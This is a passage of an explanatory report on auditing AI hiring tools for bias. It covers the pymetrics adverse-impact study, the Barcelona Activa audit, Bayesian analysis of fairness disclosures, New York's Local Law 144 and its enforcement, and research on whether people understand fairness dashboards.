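| White applicants | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected figures. The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants were only about a tenth of those tested, but they received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This is partly because some positions attracted many more applicants than others, and partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect statistically where more people apply.

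The gaps at these positions were large. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications for them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications, or about 29 more for every 100 submitted.

The share of applications is easy to confuse with the share of applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which the researchers wrote for a general audience, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. But 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to these positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one is 30.7%.

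Breaking the results down by occupation would not have revealed the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact even after correction. The corresponding figure across all positions was 0.84, which appears to be an average of the ratios for individual positions, and such an average can hide adverse impact in individual positions just as a pooled ratio can.

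Even results for a single position may combine groups that fare differently. When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, they found adverse impact on Black women at 8.5% of the positions tested, which received 43.8% of Black women's applications. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants because each group's rate was measured against the highest of eight rates instead of four. With more groups, it is more likely that one has a high rate by luck.

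### Separating real gaps from chance

To test whether each position's gap was statistically significant, as the definition of adverse impact requires, the researchers used this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom line is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the tool treated the groups alike. A gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if z is at least 1.96. For job 1 in the opening example:

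z = 0.20 ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 2.83

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test, but across 772 positions it would produce about 39 significant gaps even if every position were perfectly even. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the flagged positions.

The correction starts from each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool treated the groups alike. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. Suppose there are ten positions, and the five smallest p-values are these:

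| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

All five p-values are below 0.05, so without the correction the researcher would flag all five positions. With it, she finds the last row where the p-value is within its limit, which here is the third, and flags that position and those above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions she flags should be false alarms, which would be about four of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants.

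Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator deciding which employers to investigate might reasonably start from the longer, uncorrected list of 136, because the regulator can examine each case further before accusing anyone.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Only 40% of applicants gave their race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had given their race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect their figures to understate the total, since they could not count affected applicants who hadn't given their race or affected positions they couldn't test. This is a good argument about the number of applicants and positions, but not about the percentages, because adverse impact could have been more or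 less common in the untested positions.

People who give their race may also differ from those who don't. That risk is smaller here than on a website where rejected applicants post their results, because pymetrics asked about race right after the games, presumably before applicants knew the outcome. But the researchers couldn't rule it out.

Looking at positions one by one can also miss gaps, because each position has fewer applicants. If race data were spread evenly, an average position would have about 86 Black applicants and 342 white applicants who had given their race. With a selection rate of 58.3% for white applicants, the gap would have to be about 12 percentage points to be significant, which means a ratio of about 0.80. After the correction, it would have to be wider still. Pooling can average a gap away, but results for one position may not distinguish a gap from chance variation,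 so a position that the researchers did not flag may still have one.

### Why the pooled ratio looked acceptable

Stanford HAI's article explains the contrast with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. In the real data, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't explain much of the contrast. Small differences at many positions can have the same effect.

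For example, suppose every position recommends 58.3% of white applicants. Three-quarters of Black applicants' applications go to positions that recommend 60% of them, and a quarter go to positions that recommend 30%. The pooled rate for Black applicants is then:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%

This matches the real pooled rate, and the pooled ratio is still 0.90, yet a quarter of the applications went to positions with a ratio of 0.51. These figures are only one possible breakdown of the published totals. The groups may also have applied to positions with different selection rates, which would change the pooled ratio without changing how fair any position was.

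Someone who learns of the study could make the opposite mistake and distrust every pymetrics recommendation. In nearly nine in ten of the positions tested, the researchers could not establish any adverse impact on Black applicants. A recruiter needs the figures for the position she is filling, which neither the company's pooled ratio nor the study's headline percentage provides.

### Replies to the study

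The company has said little in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, and Marketplace (2026) could not reach pymetrics before publication. The data agreement allowed the company to have any remedial work described in a publication that reported negative findings, but the published paper describes none.

On the employers' side, DirectEmployers (2026) accepted the central point about method. It said that US employment law already requires a separate analysis for each position, and that employers remain accountable for decisions they make with a vendor's algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend position-by-position analysis to regulators, and warn that guidance on New York City's reporting rules appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

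The study is still open to reasonable objections. It counted any score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation, as pymetrics advised, but some employers divided applicants into three or five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a better or worse ratio than the study gives. The records also span four years, and the company told its auditors that it replaced any model that failed its later checks. Some of the positions with adverse impact may therefore have had a new model by the end, but the study doesn't show how often this happened.

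The researchers also had no measure of applicants' ability. They could compare selection rates but not error rates or precision, so a defender of the tool could argue that some of the gaps reflect real differences in how well applicants suited the job. That argument would not show that the tool complied with the four-fifths rule, which concerns selection rates. But under US law adverse impact does not by itself make a practice illegal, and the researchers could not tell whether an equally useful and less discriminatory method was available. As a rough comparison, they mention an experiment with fictitious applications that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions at large US companies. The methods are too different to say whether pymetrics did better or worse than those employers.

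### The same people rejected everywhere

Perfectly equal results for every position can still hide how many applicants get no recommendation at all. Suppose 100 people apply for two jobs, and each job's tool recommends 50 of them. If the two tools' recommendations are independent, about 25 people will get none. If both tools recommend the same 50 people, the other 50 will get none. Each tool's selection rate is 50% in both cases.

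Bommasani and colleagues found more of this overlap than chance would produce. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would get none. In their own comparison, which accounts for the rejection rate at each position, the researchers also found an excess, however many positions people applied to. They found no excess in the experiment with fictitious applications, where the employers did not all use the same vendor.

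One reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so applicants who thought they were getting a second chance were often judged on the same results. Only 522 people submitted ten applications, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation.

These applicants may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose, but the researchers had no data on ability and could not tell. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models. Even so, a person could easily apply to several positions and not be recommended for any of them.

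### An even tool in an uneven process

A vendor's figures cover only the tool's recommendations, but applicants care whether they get the job. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and a recruiter then shortlists 30 of those men and 20 of those women. The tool's impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.67. Recruiters can also narrow a gap, as in the Danish data from Jobindex, where they contacted women and men at more even rates than the tool's top recommendations would have produced.

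Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited such a process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer submits a vacancy, an agency analyst turns it into search terms and filters and uses them to search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. The analyst reviews the resulting profiles and sends a shortlist to the employer, who makes the final choice. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

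Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the shortlists differed by type of vacancy:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
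| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for full-time and better-paid work. The overall hiring figures do not show this difference. They are also less reliable than the shortlisting figures, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist.

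Combining the years also hides that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more candidates competed for each vacancy. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the process had become fairer or only more selective.

The audit can't show whether the tool or the analysts using it caused the gaps. TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates. It let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, or why they left someone off a shortlist. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, and 24% of records didn't list a gender. The gap for full-time jobs could reflect women's preferences, although Galdón-Clavell argues that it can't because analysts, not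 candidates, chose the vacancies. An analyst may have known that a candidate wanted shorter hours. Analysts may also have been responding to differences in experience that the data don't contain.

If TalentClue ranked men and women evenly but the analysts favoured men for full-time jobs, a certificate of the platform's fairness would be accurate, yet a woman who trusted it would still face worse odds for those jobs. If the platform ranked women lower and the analysts partly corrected for it, figures for the whole process would make the platform look fairer than it was. An applicant therefore mainly needs results for the whole process, while an agency deciding whether to replace its software needs results for each stage.

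People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the data. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records while preparing the data. No impact ratio could have revealed their absence, because a group with no recorded candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed it only by comparing the agency's candidates with official figures for the city's workforce.

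## When a fairness disclosure is evidence and when it is persuasion

Researchers found the gaps at pymetrics and Barcelona Activa by obtaining the records. Most applicants and recruiters never see such records and have to judge a tool by what its vendor or the employer discloses. A disclosure can be entirely true and still give them no reason to think the tool is fair.

### The evidence test

A disclosure is evidence of fairness only if fair tools are likelier to carry it than unfair ones. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much difference it should make:

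odds of fairness after the disclosure = odds before × [P(disclosure | fair) ÷ P(disclosure | unfair)]

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a quarter of all screening tools are fair, so the odds are 1 to 3. If 90% of fair tools have a certain seal and 30% of unfair ones do, the likelihood ratio is 3. A recruiter who sees the seal should raise the odds to 3 to 3, a 50% chance that the tool is fair. A missing seal is also evidence, because only 10% of fair tools lack it, compared with 70% of unfair ones. The odds then fall to 1 to 21, a chance of less than 5%.

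Now suppose the certifier relaxes its checks until 90% of unfair tools have the seal too. The likelihood ratio drops to 1, and recruiters who see the seal should keep their original estimate of 25%. The seal looks the same as before, and no vendor has lied about having it.

A true statement, such as that the software does not receive applicants' sex, is not evidence of fairness if unfair vendors can make it as easily as fair ones.

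Several disclosures may also be only one piece of evidence. Suppose the recruiter sees the original, stricter seal, then a press release about it, then a line about it in a brochure. All three rest on the same check, so she should triple the odds only once, which brings her to 50%. If she tripled them each time, she would reach 9 to 1, or 90%.

### A calibrated buyer with a weak certificate

Whoever designs a disclosure can sway even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

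With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

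Kamenica and Gentzkow don't discuss algorithmic fairness, but their numbers can illustrate it. Suppose 30 of 100 tools are fair, and a certifier that works for the vendors certifies all of those and three in seven of the rest:

| | Fair | Unfair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not certified | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half the certified tools are fair and none of the others are, so an employer that puts the chance of fairness at 50% for a certified tool and 0% for any other is perfectly calibrated. Yet the certificate separates fair tools from unfair ones poorly. The employer's trust in a fair tool is always 50%, and its trust in an unfair one averages 21%, because three-sevenths of the unfair tools are also certified. This 29-point difference would be 100 points if only fair tools could get the certificate.

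The certificate doesn't improve the employer's decisions either. Suppose the employer buys any tool with at least a 50% chance of being fair, and considers buying an unfair tool as bad as passing over a fair one. Without certificates, it buys nothing, which is right for the 70 unfair tools. With certificates, it buys the 60 certified tools and is right about 30 of them. It is also right to refuse the 40 uncertified tools, so it again makes 70 correct decisions. The vendors, however, sell 60 tools instead of none.

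The certifier can't certify any more unfair tools. With one more, only 30 of 61 certified tools (49%) would be fair, and the employer would stop buying. Certificates are more informative when buyers demand a higher chance of fairness. If employers insisted on 75%, the certifier could certify only ten unfair tools.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. A real buyer may know much less. An employer that thought only fair tools could get the certificate would be 100% confident in every certified tool and wrong about half of them. To calibrate its trust, it needs to know how often unfair tools pass, which it can't learn from the certificate itself.

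### When silence should expose an unfair tool

A more hopeful theory is that competition forces vendors to reveal how fair their tools are. It comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 each analysed disclosure by people who can stay silent but can't lie. In Frechette's (2017) classification, the sender in these models makes verifiable claims but no commitment in advance, while the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does commit.

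Suppose four vendors have tools with impact ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. Each knows its own ratio and can prove it at no cost. If all four stay silent, buyers will assume each tool has the average ratio, about 0.79, so the vendor with 0.95 gains by publishing. The average of the three silent vendors is then 0.73, so the vendor with 0.85 publishes too. The remaining two average 0.68, so the vendor with 0.75 publishes. Only the vendor with 0.60 is still silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it has the worst ratio.

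If hiring worked like this, there would be little need for a disclosure law. But several of the theory's assumptions fail.

Buyers have to notice a vendor's silence and know what it means. An applicant reading a careers page may not know that the employer uses a screening tool. Even a buyer who knows about the tool may not know whether the vendor has ever measured its results. If most silent vendors have never measured theirs, and buyers guess that those vendors' tools average 0.80, the vendor with 0.75 does better by staying silent too.

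The theory also assumes that every vendor discloses the same measure, but a vendor can often choose the measure after seeing the results. Suppose a fair tool has a 90% chance of passing any given measure and an unfair one has a 50% chance. If every vendor has to publish the same measure, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If each can pick the best of five, nearly all fair tools and about 97% of unfair ones will pass at least one, and the ratio falls to 1.03. This assumes the five results are independent; if they tend to agree, an unfair tool is less likely to pass at least one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for a similar practice, in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering figures.

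Sometimes nobody has the demographic data needed for a fairness audit. Only 40% of pymetrics applicants gave their race. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* that European privacy law bars companies by default from processing information such as ethnicity, particularly without valid consent. Some scholars doubt that applicants can consent freely, because the employer has so much power over them.

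Finally, disclosure can lead to expensive lawsuits, because a rejected applicant's lawyer can cite a published ratio of 0.75. A company may therefore prefer not to measure its results at all.

### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, making disclosure compulsory. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, according to its list of frequently asked questions.

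An independent auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor compares the groups' selection rates if the tool recommends applicants, or the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample if the tool only scores them.

The second method can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

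Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might break other laws against discrimination. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some past data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice.

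Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would have to publish an audit. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

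### What employers posted

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find these disclosures. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
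|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. They may have had no screening tool, a tool they considered exempt, or an audit still under way. They may have sent notices by email, or posted documents where the students didn't find them. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent those that recruit for warehouses or shops.

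Some employers may have had a report and withheld it. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. Concealment can be a sensible risk because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

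A hypothetical set of 100 employers shows what this does to the evidence:

| | Employers | Post an audit | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No covered tool | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Fair tool | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Unfair tool | 15 | 1 | 14 |

A posted audit is strong evidence of fairness here, because 10 of the 11 employers that post one have a fair tool. The absence of an audit is almost useless as evidence, because it should raise an applicant's estimate of the chance that an employer uses an unfair tool only from 15% to 16% (14 out of 89). If she knew that the employer used a covered tool, the absence of an audit would mean a 74% chance that the tool was unfair (14 out of 19), but she has no list of the employers that use these tools.

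Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Selective posting, fair tools or poor measurement could each explain that. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them, so employers do sometimes publish unfavourable figures. The two results differ less than they seem to, because one audit contains many ratios, and some will be low by chance when groups are small.

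### How much a posted audit can show

The quality of a posted audit also affects its likelihood ratio. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did so. In the worst of these, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the figures had nothing to do with the tool. Random scores will usually look even between large groups whether or not the tool is fair, so a good result is no evidence of fairness.

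Most reports used real applicants, but 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, so the published ratio of their selection rates was 0.83. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.56. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.11.

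If all the applicants whom the auditor could not classify belonged to a single group, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show how many published passes depend on the unclassified applicants, not how many tools are unfair.

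A posted audit may also contain little of the employer's own data, since the rules allow auditors to pool results from several employers and several jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies had posted reports with identical figures, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published results from the same analyses. They could not identify which job the employer used the tool for in 62% of audits.

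Companies sometimes claimed far more than these audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. If failures are never published, readers can't tell how hard it is to pass.

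### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement since

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

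Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under Local Law 144 and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They say the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

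All 32 companies had published something, and DCWP found them through lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. A company was therefore much less likely to be reviewed if it posted nothing than if it posted a flawed audit, which gives employers another reason not to publish.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. While that policy stands, enforcement will depend on complaints from applicants, who often can't see the tools.

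The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, so a few well-publicised penalties could change employers' calculations considerably. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

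### Rules in Europe and other states

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop the tools. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as "high-risk". According to He and colleagues, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine them for bias and keep monitoring them once they are in use.

Those duties won't apply to hiring tools until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. An amending regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management. A ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, however, has applied since February 2025.

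Once the standards exist, the law will presume that any tool following them meets the matching requirements. Applicants may still learn little from a statement that a tool "complies with the AI Act", because this should be true of every tool legally on sale. If the Act works, it will help applicants mainly by removing the worst tools from the market. In terms of Bayes' rule, the Act would raise the prior odds that a tool is fair, and the statement would barely change them.

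Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, require employers to give notice about their use of AI and prohibit discriminatory uses of it in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This notice is not evidence of fairness, because employers must give it whether or not their use of AI is fair. But applicants who receive it know there is a tool to ask about, which they can't count on learning in New York. California regulators are also increasing their scrutiny of AI hiring tools (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026).

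### What regulators can do with a disclosure

Local Law 144 relies partly on applicants to read the audits and avoid biased employers, which looks unrealistic. The students in Wright and colleagues' study had training and half an hour per employer, and often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

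Regulators can make better use of the same documents than job applicants can, because they can follow up on weak evidence. An applicant can't demand the underlying records, and she may apply anyway if she needs the job. Suppose 1,000 tools have published audits and 100 of the tools are unfair. The audits show a ratio below 0.8 for 70 of the unfair tools and, by chance or because of poor data, for 90 of the fair ones. A regulator that investigated all 160 would find 70 unfair tools, compared with an expected 16 if it picked 160 tools at random.

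New York's experience gives this argument some support. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among companies that DCWP had almost entirely cleared, and they had published audits to check. Researchers had done much of the earlier work by finding and listing those audits. But nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that its design makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

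Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency, in a standard format, for a public website, and to keep old audits available. Some employers now post each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erases the earlier figures. A public collection would make audits easier to find and compare, but it would not expose an employer that never submits one. To find those employers, a regulator needs to know who uses the tools. In the hypothetical set of 100 employers, a register of covered tools would cut the list of silent employers from 89 to 19, of which 14 have an unfair tool.

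Regulators would still need applicants' data. A survey of 833 job seekers in Europe asked about a method that might make people more willing to share it. A service splits each answer into two numbers. If 1 stands for "woman" and the service draws the random number 37, it sends 38 to a trusted third party and −36 to the employer. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but their average is 1. Software can combine the two sets to calculate each group's hiring rate without showing anyone an individual's answer. Participants put privacy first when asked directly what mattered to them, but gave more weight to the fairness goal and to payment when choosing between imaginary schemes. They also trusted research centres more than companies. People may act differently when a real employer asks for their data.

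The main objection to compulsory publication is that it penalizes employers for measuring honestly. An employer that measures its results carefully and posts a ratio of 0.75 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that avoids measuring gives none. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but they would also have kept the audits from the researchers who compiled the lists that DCWP, New York's regulator, used. DCWP also missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found in companies DCWP had already reviewed.

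## Whether people understand fairness displays, and what improves their judgment

A published audit helps only people who can understand it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, all recruited through Prolific, understood audit figures. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that the researchers designed with HR staff for people without technical training.

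### A dashboard with four fairness measures

The dashboard showed results for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It differs slightly from a screening tool, because a biased version leaves people without suggestions rather than rejecting their applications. Verheyden and colleagues invented 10,000 candidates and built in known disadvantages so they could check participants' answers. For example, they gave women two fewer skills than men on average, and the algorithm matched candidates to vacancies by skills.

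For any group, such as women or people aged 18 to 33, participants could see four measures:

- Group balance: how the group's rate of suggestions compares with the average rate.
- Impact ratio: calculated in the same way as for the call-centre tool.
- Consistency: how often similar candidates get the same recommendation.
- What-if fairness: how often a recommendation would change if only a trait such as sex changed.

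FairAware combined these measures into an overall fairness score, and users could set each measure's weight. The main page listed the three groups with the worst scores and marked good and bad values in traffic-light colours.

Participants went through a nine-minute tutorial and then took a test of their understanding. Next they spent about 17 minutes on three tasks: naming the most disadvantaged group for a trait of their choice, setting the weights, and looking for a cause of the bias. Afterwards they retook the test.

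Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". The remaining 14 answered incorrectly, but only four of them named the wrong group. Most of the others gave answers too vague to count.

Understanding was much poorer. The median test score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. The improvement was statistically significant, but there was no comparison group, so people may have improved simply because they had taken the test before. The first test also came after the tutorial, so people who had never seen the dashboard might have scored even lower.

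Participants also rated how well they felt they understood the dashboard. These ratings correlated at 0.51 with how familiar people were with fairness measures, but at only 0.26 with their test scores. Familiarity correlated only weakly with the scores (0.20, which could be due to chance). An HR manager who has often heard of the impact ratio may therefore feel confident about it but read it no better than a job seeker. When asked to explain an answer, one confident participant wrote "because it is very clear". HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly on any of the main measures.

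The correlation of 0.26 may make people look more overconfident than they were, because the ratings and the test covered different things. One of the four statements participants rated was that they knew how to get insights from the system even though they didn't understand exactly how it worked, while 72% of the test's points were about the overall score. Someone could honestly say she knew how to use the dashboard and still do badly on the test.

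The results are harder to dismiss for one test question, which asked what the call-centre tool's impact ratio of 0.75 means. Before the tasks, 40 people chose the right answer from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain the measure in their own words, with the list still in view. After the tasks, 43 chose the right answer, and again 16 of them could not explain it. The ratio is also easy to get backwards. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues write that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, which is the opposite of their own definition.

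### Why people could spot a bias without understanding it

To name the most disadvantaged group, participants only had to find the worst score, which the colours and rankings helped them do. They could do this without knowing what the score measured, and those who understood the dashboard better were no more likely to name the right group. Participants who succeeded had spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger. Verheyden and colleagues did not assign the extra time, so it may not have caused the success; more careful people may have both worked more slowly and answered better.

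A recruiter's task is harder because she also has to decide whether the lowest group's score is bad enough to matter. Some group always has the lowest score, even if the tool is fair. None of the tasks in Verheyden and colleagues' study required this judgment. Every participant examined an algorithm with bias built in, so the study can't show whether a fair one would have reassured people. It also didn't measure trust.

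An overall score can also mislead people who don't understand its parts. Suppose women score 90 on three of the measures and 30 on the impact ratio. With equal weights, the overall score is 75. If a user cuts the weight of the impact ratio to 10% and divides the rest equally, the score rises to 84, although the results haven't changed. A manager who sees only the new score may think the tool has improved.

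### How wording and format affect people's judgment

Some fairness measures are harder to understand than others. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) first gave 147 people a rule requiring equal selection rates and asked nine questions about it. On average, participants answered 6.2 questions correctly. Seven of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing every time would give an average of at least 3.5 correct answers.

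In a second study, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules. The rule required equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both of the last two. On average, people answered 53% of the questions correctly, excluding questions that Saha and colleagues dropped for measuring understanding poorly.

People found equal false negative rates the hardest rule to understand, scoring about 11 percentage points lower on it than on equal selection rates. The comparison is rough because only four questions remained for the first rule and seven for the second. Saha and colleagues suspect that people struggled to see why an employer would reject qualified applicants at all.

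Stating a fairness rule in terms of offers instead of rejections might help. An auditor can replace "qualified men and women are equally likely to be turned down" with "qualified men and women are equally likely to get an offer" without changing the rule. If 25% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women miss out on an offer, then 75% of each get one. Saha and colleagues did not compare the two wordings.

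In the second study, people's confidence in their understanding was unrelated to their scores. In both studies, people who understood a rule better tended to like it less, though the link was weak in the second (a correlation of about 0.11 between understanding and dislike). Perhaps they noticed the compromises that any such rule involves. If an employer asks applicants whether they approve of its fairness rule, some of the strongest approval may therefore come from people who have misunderstood it.

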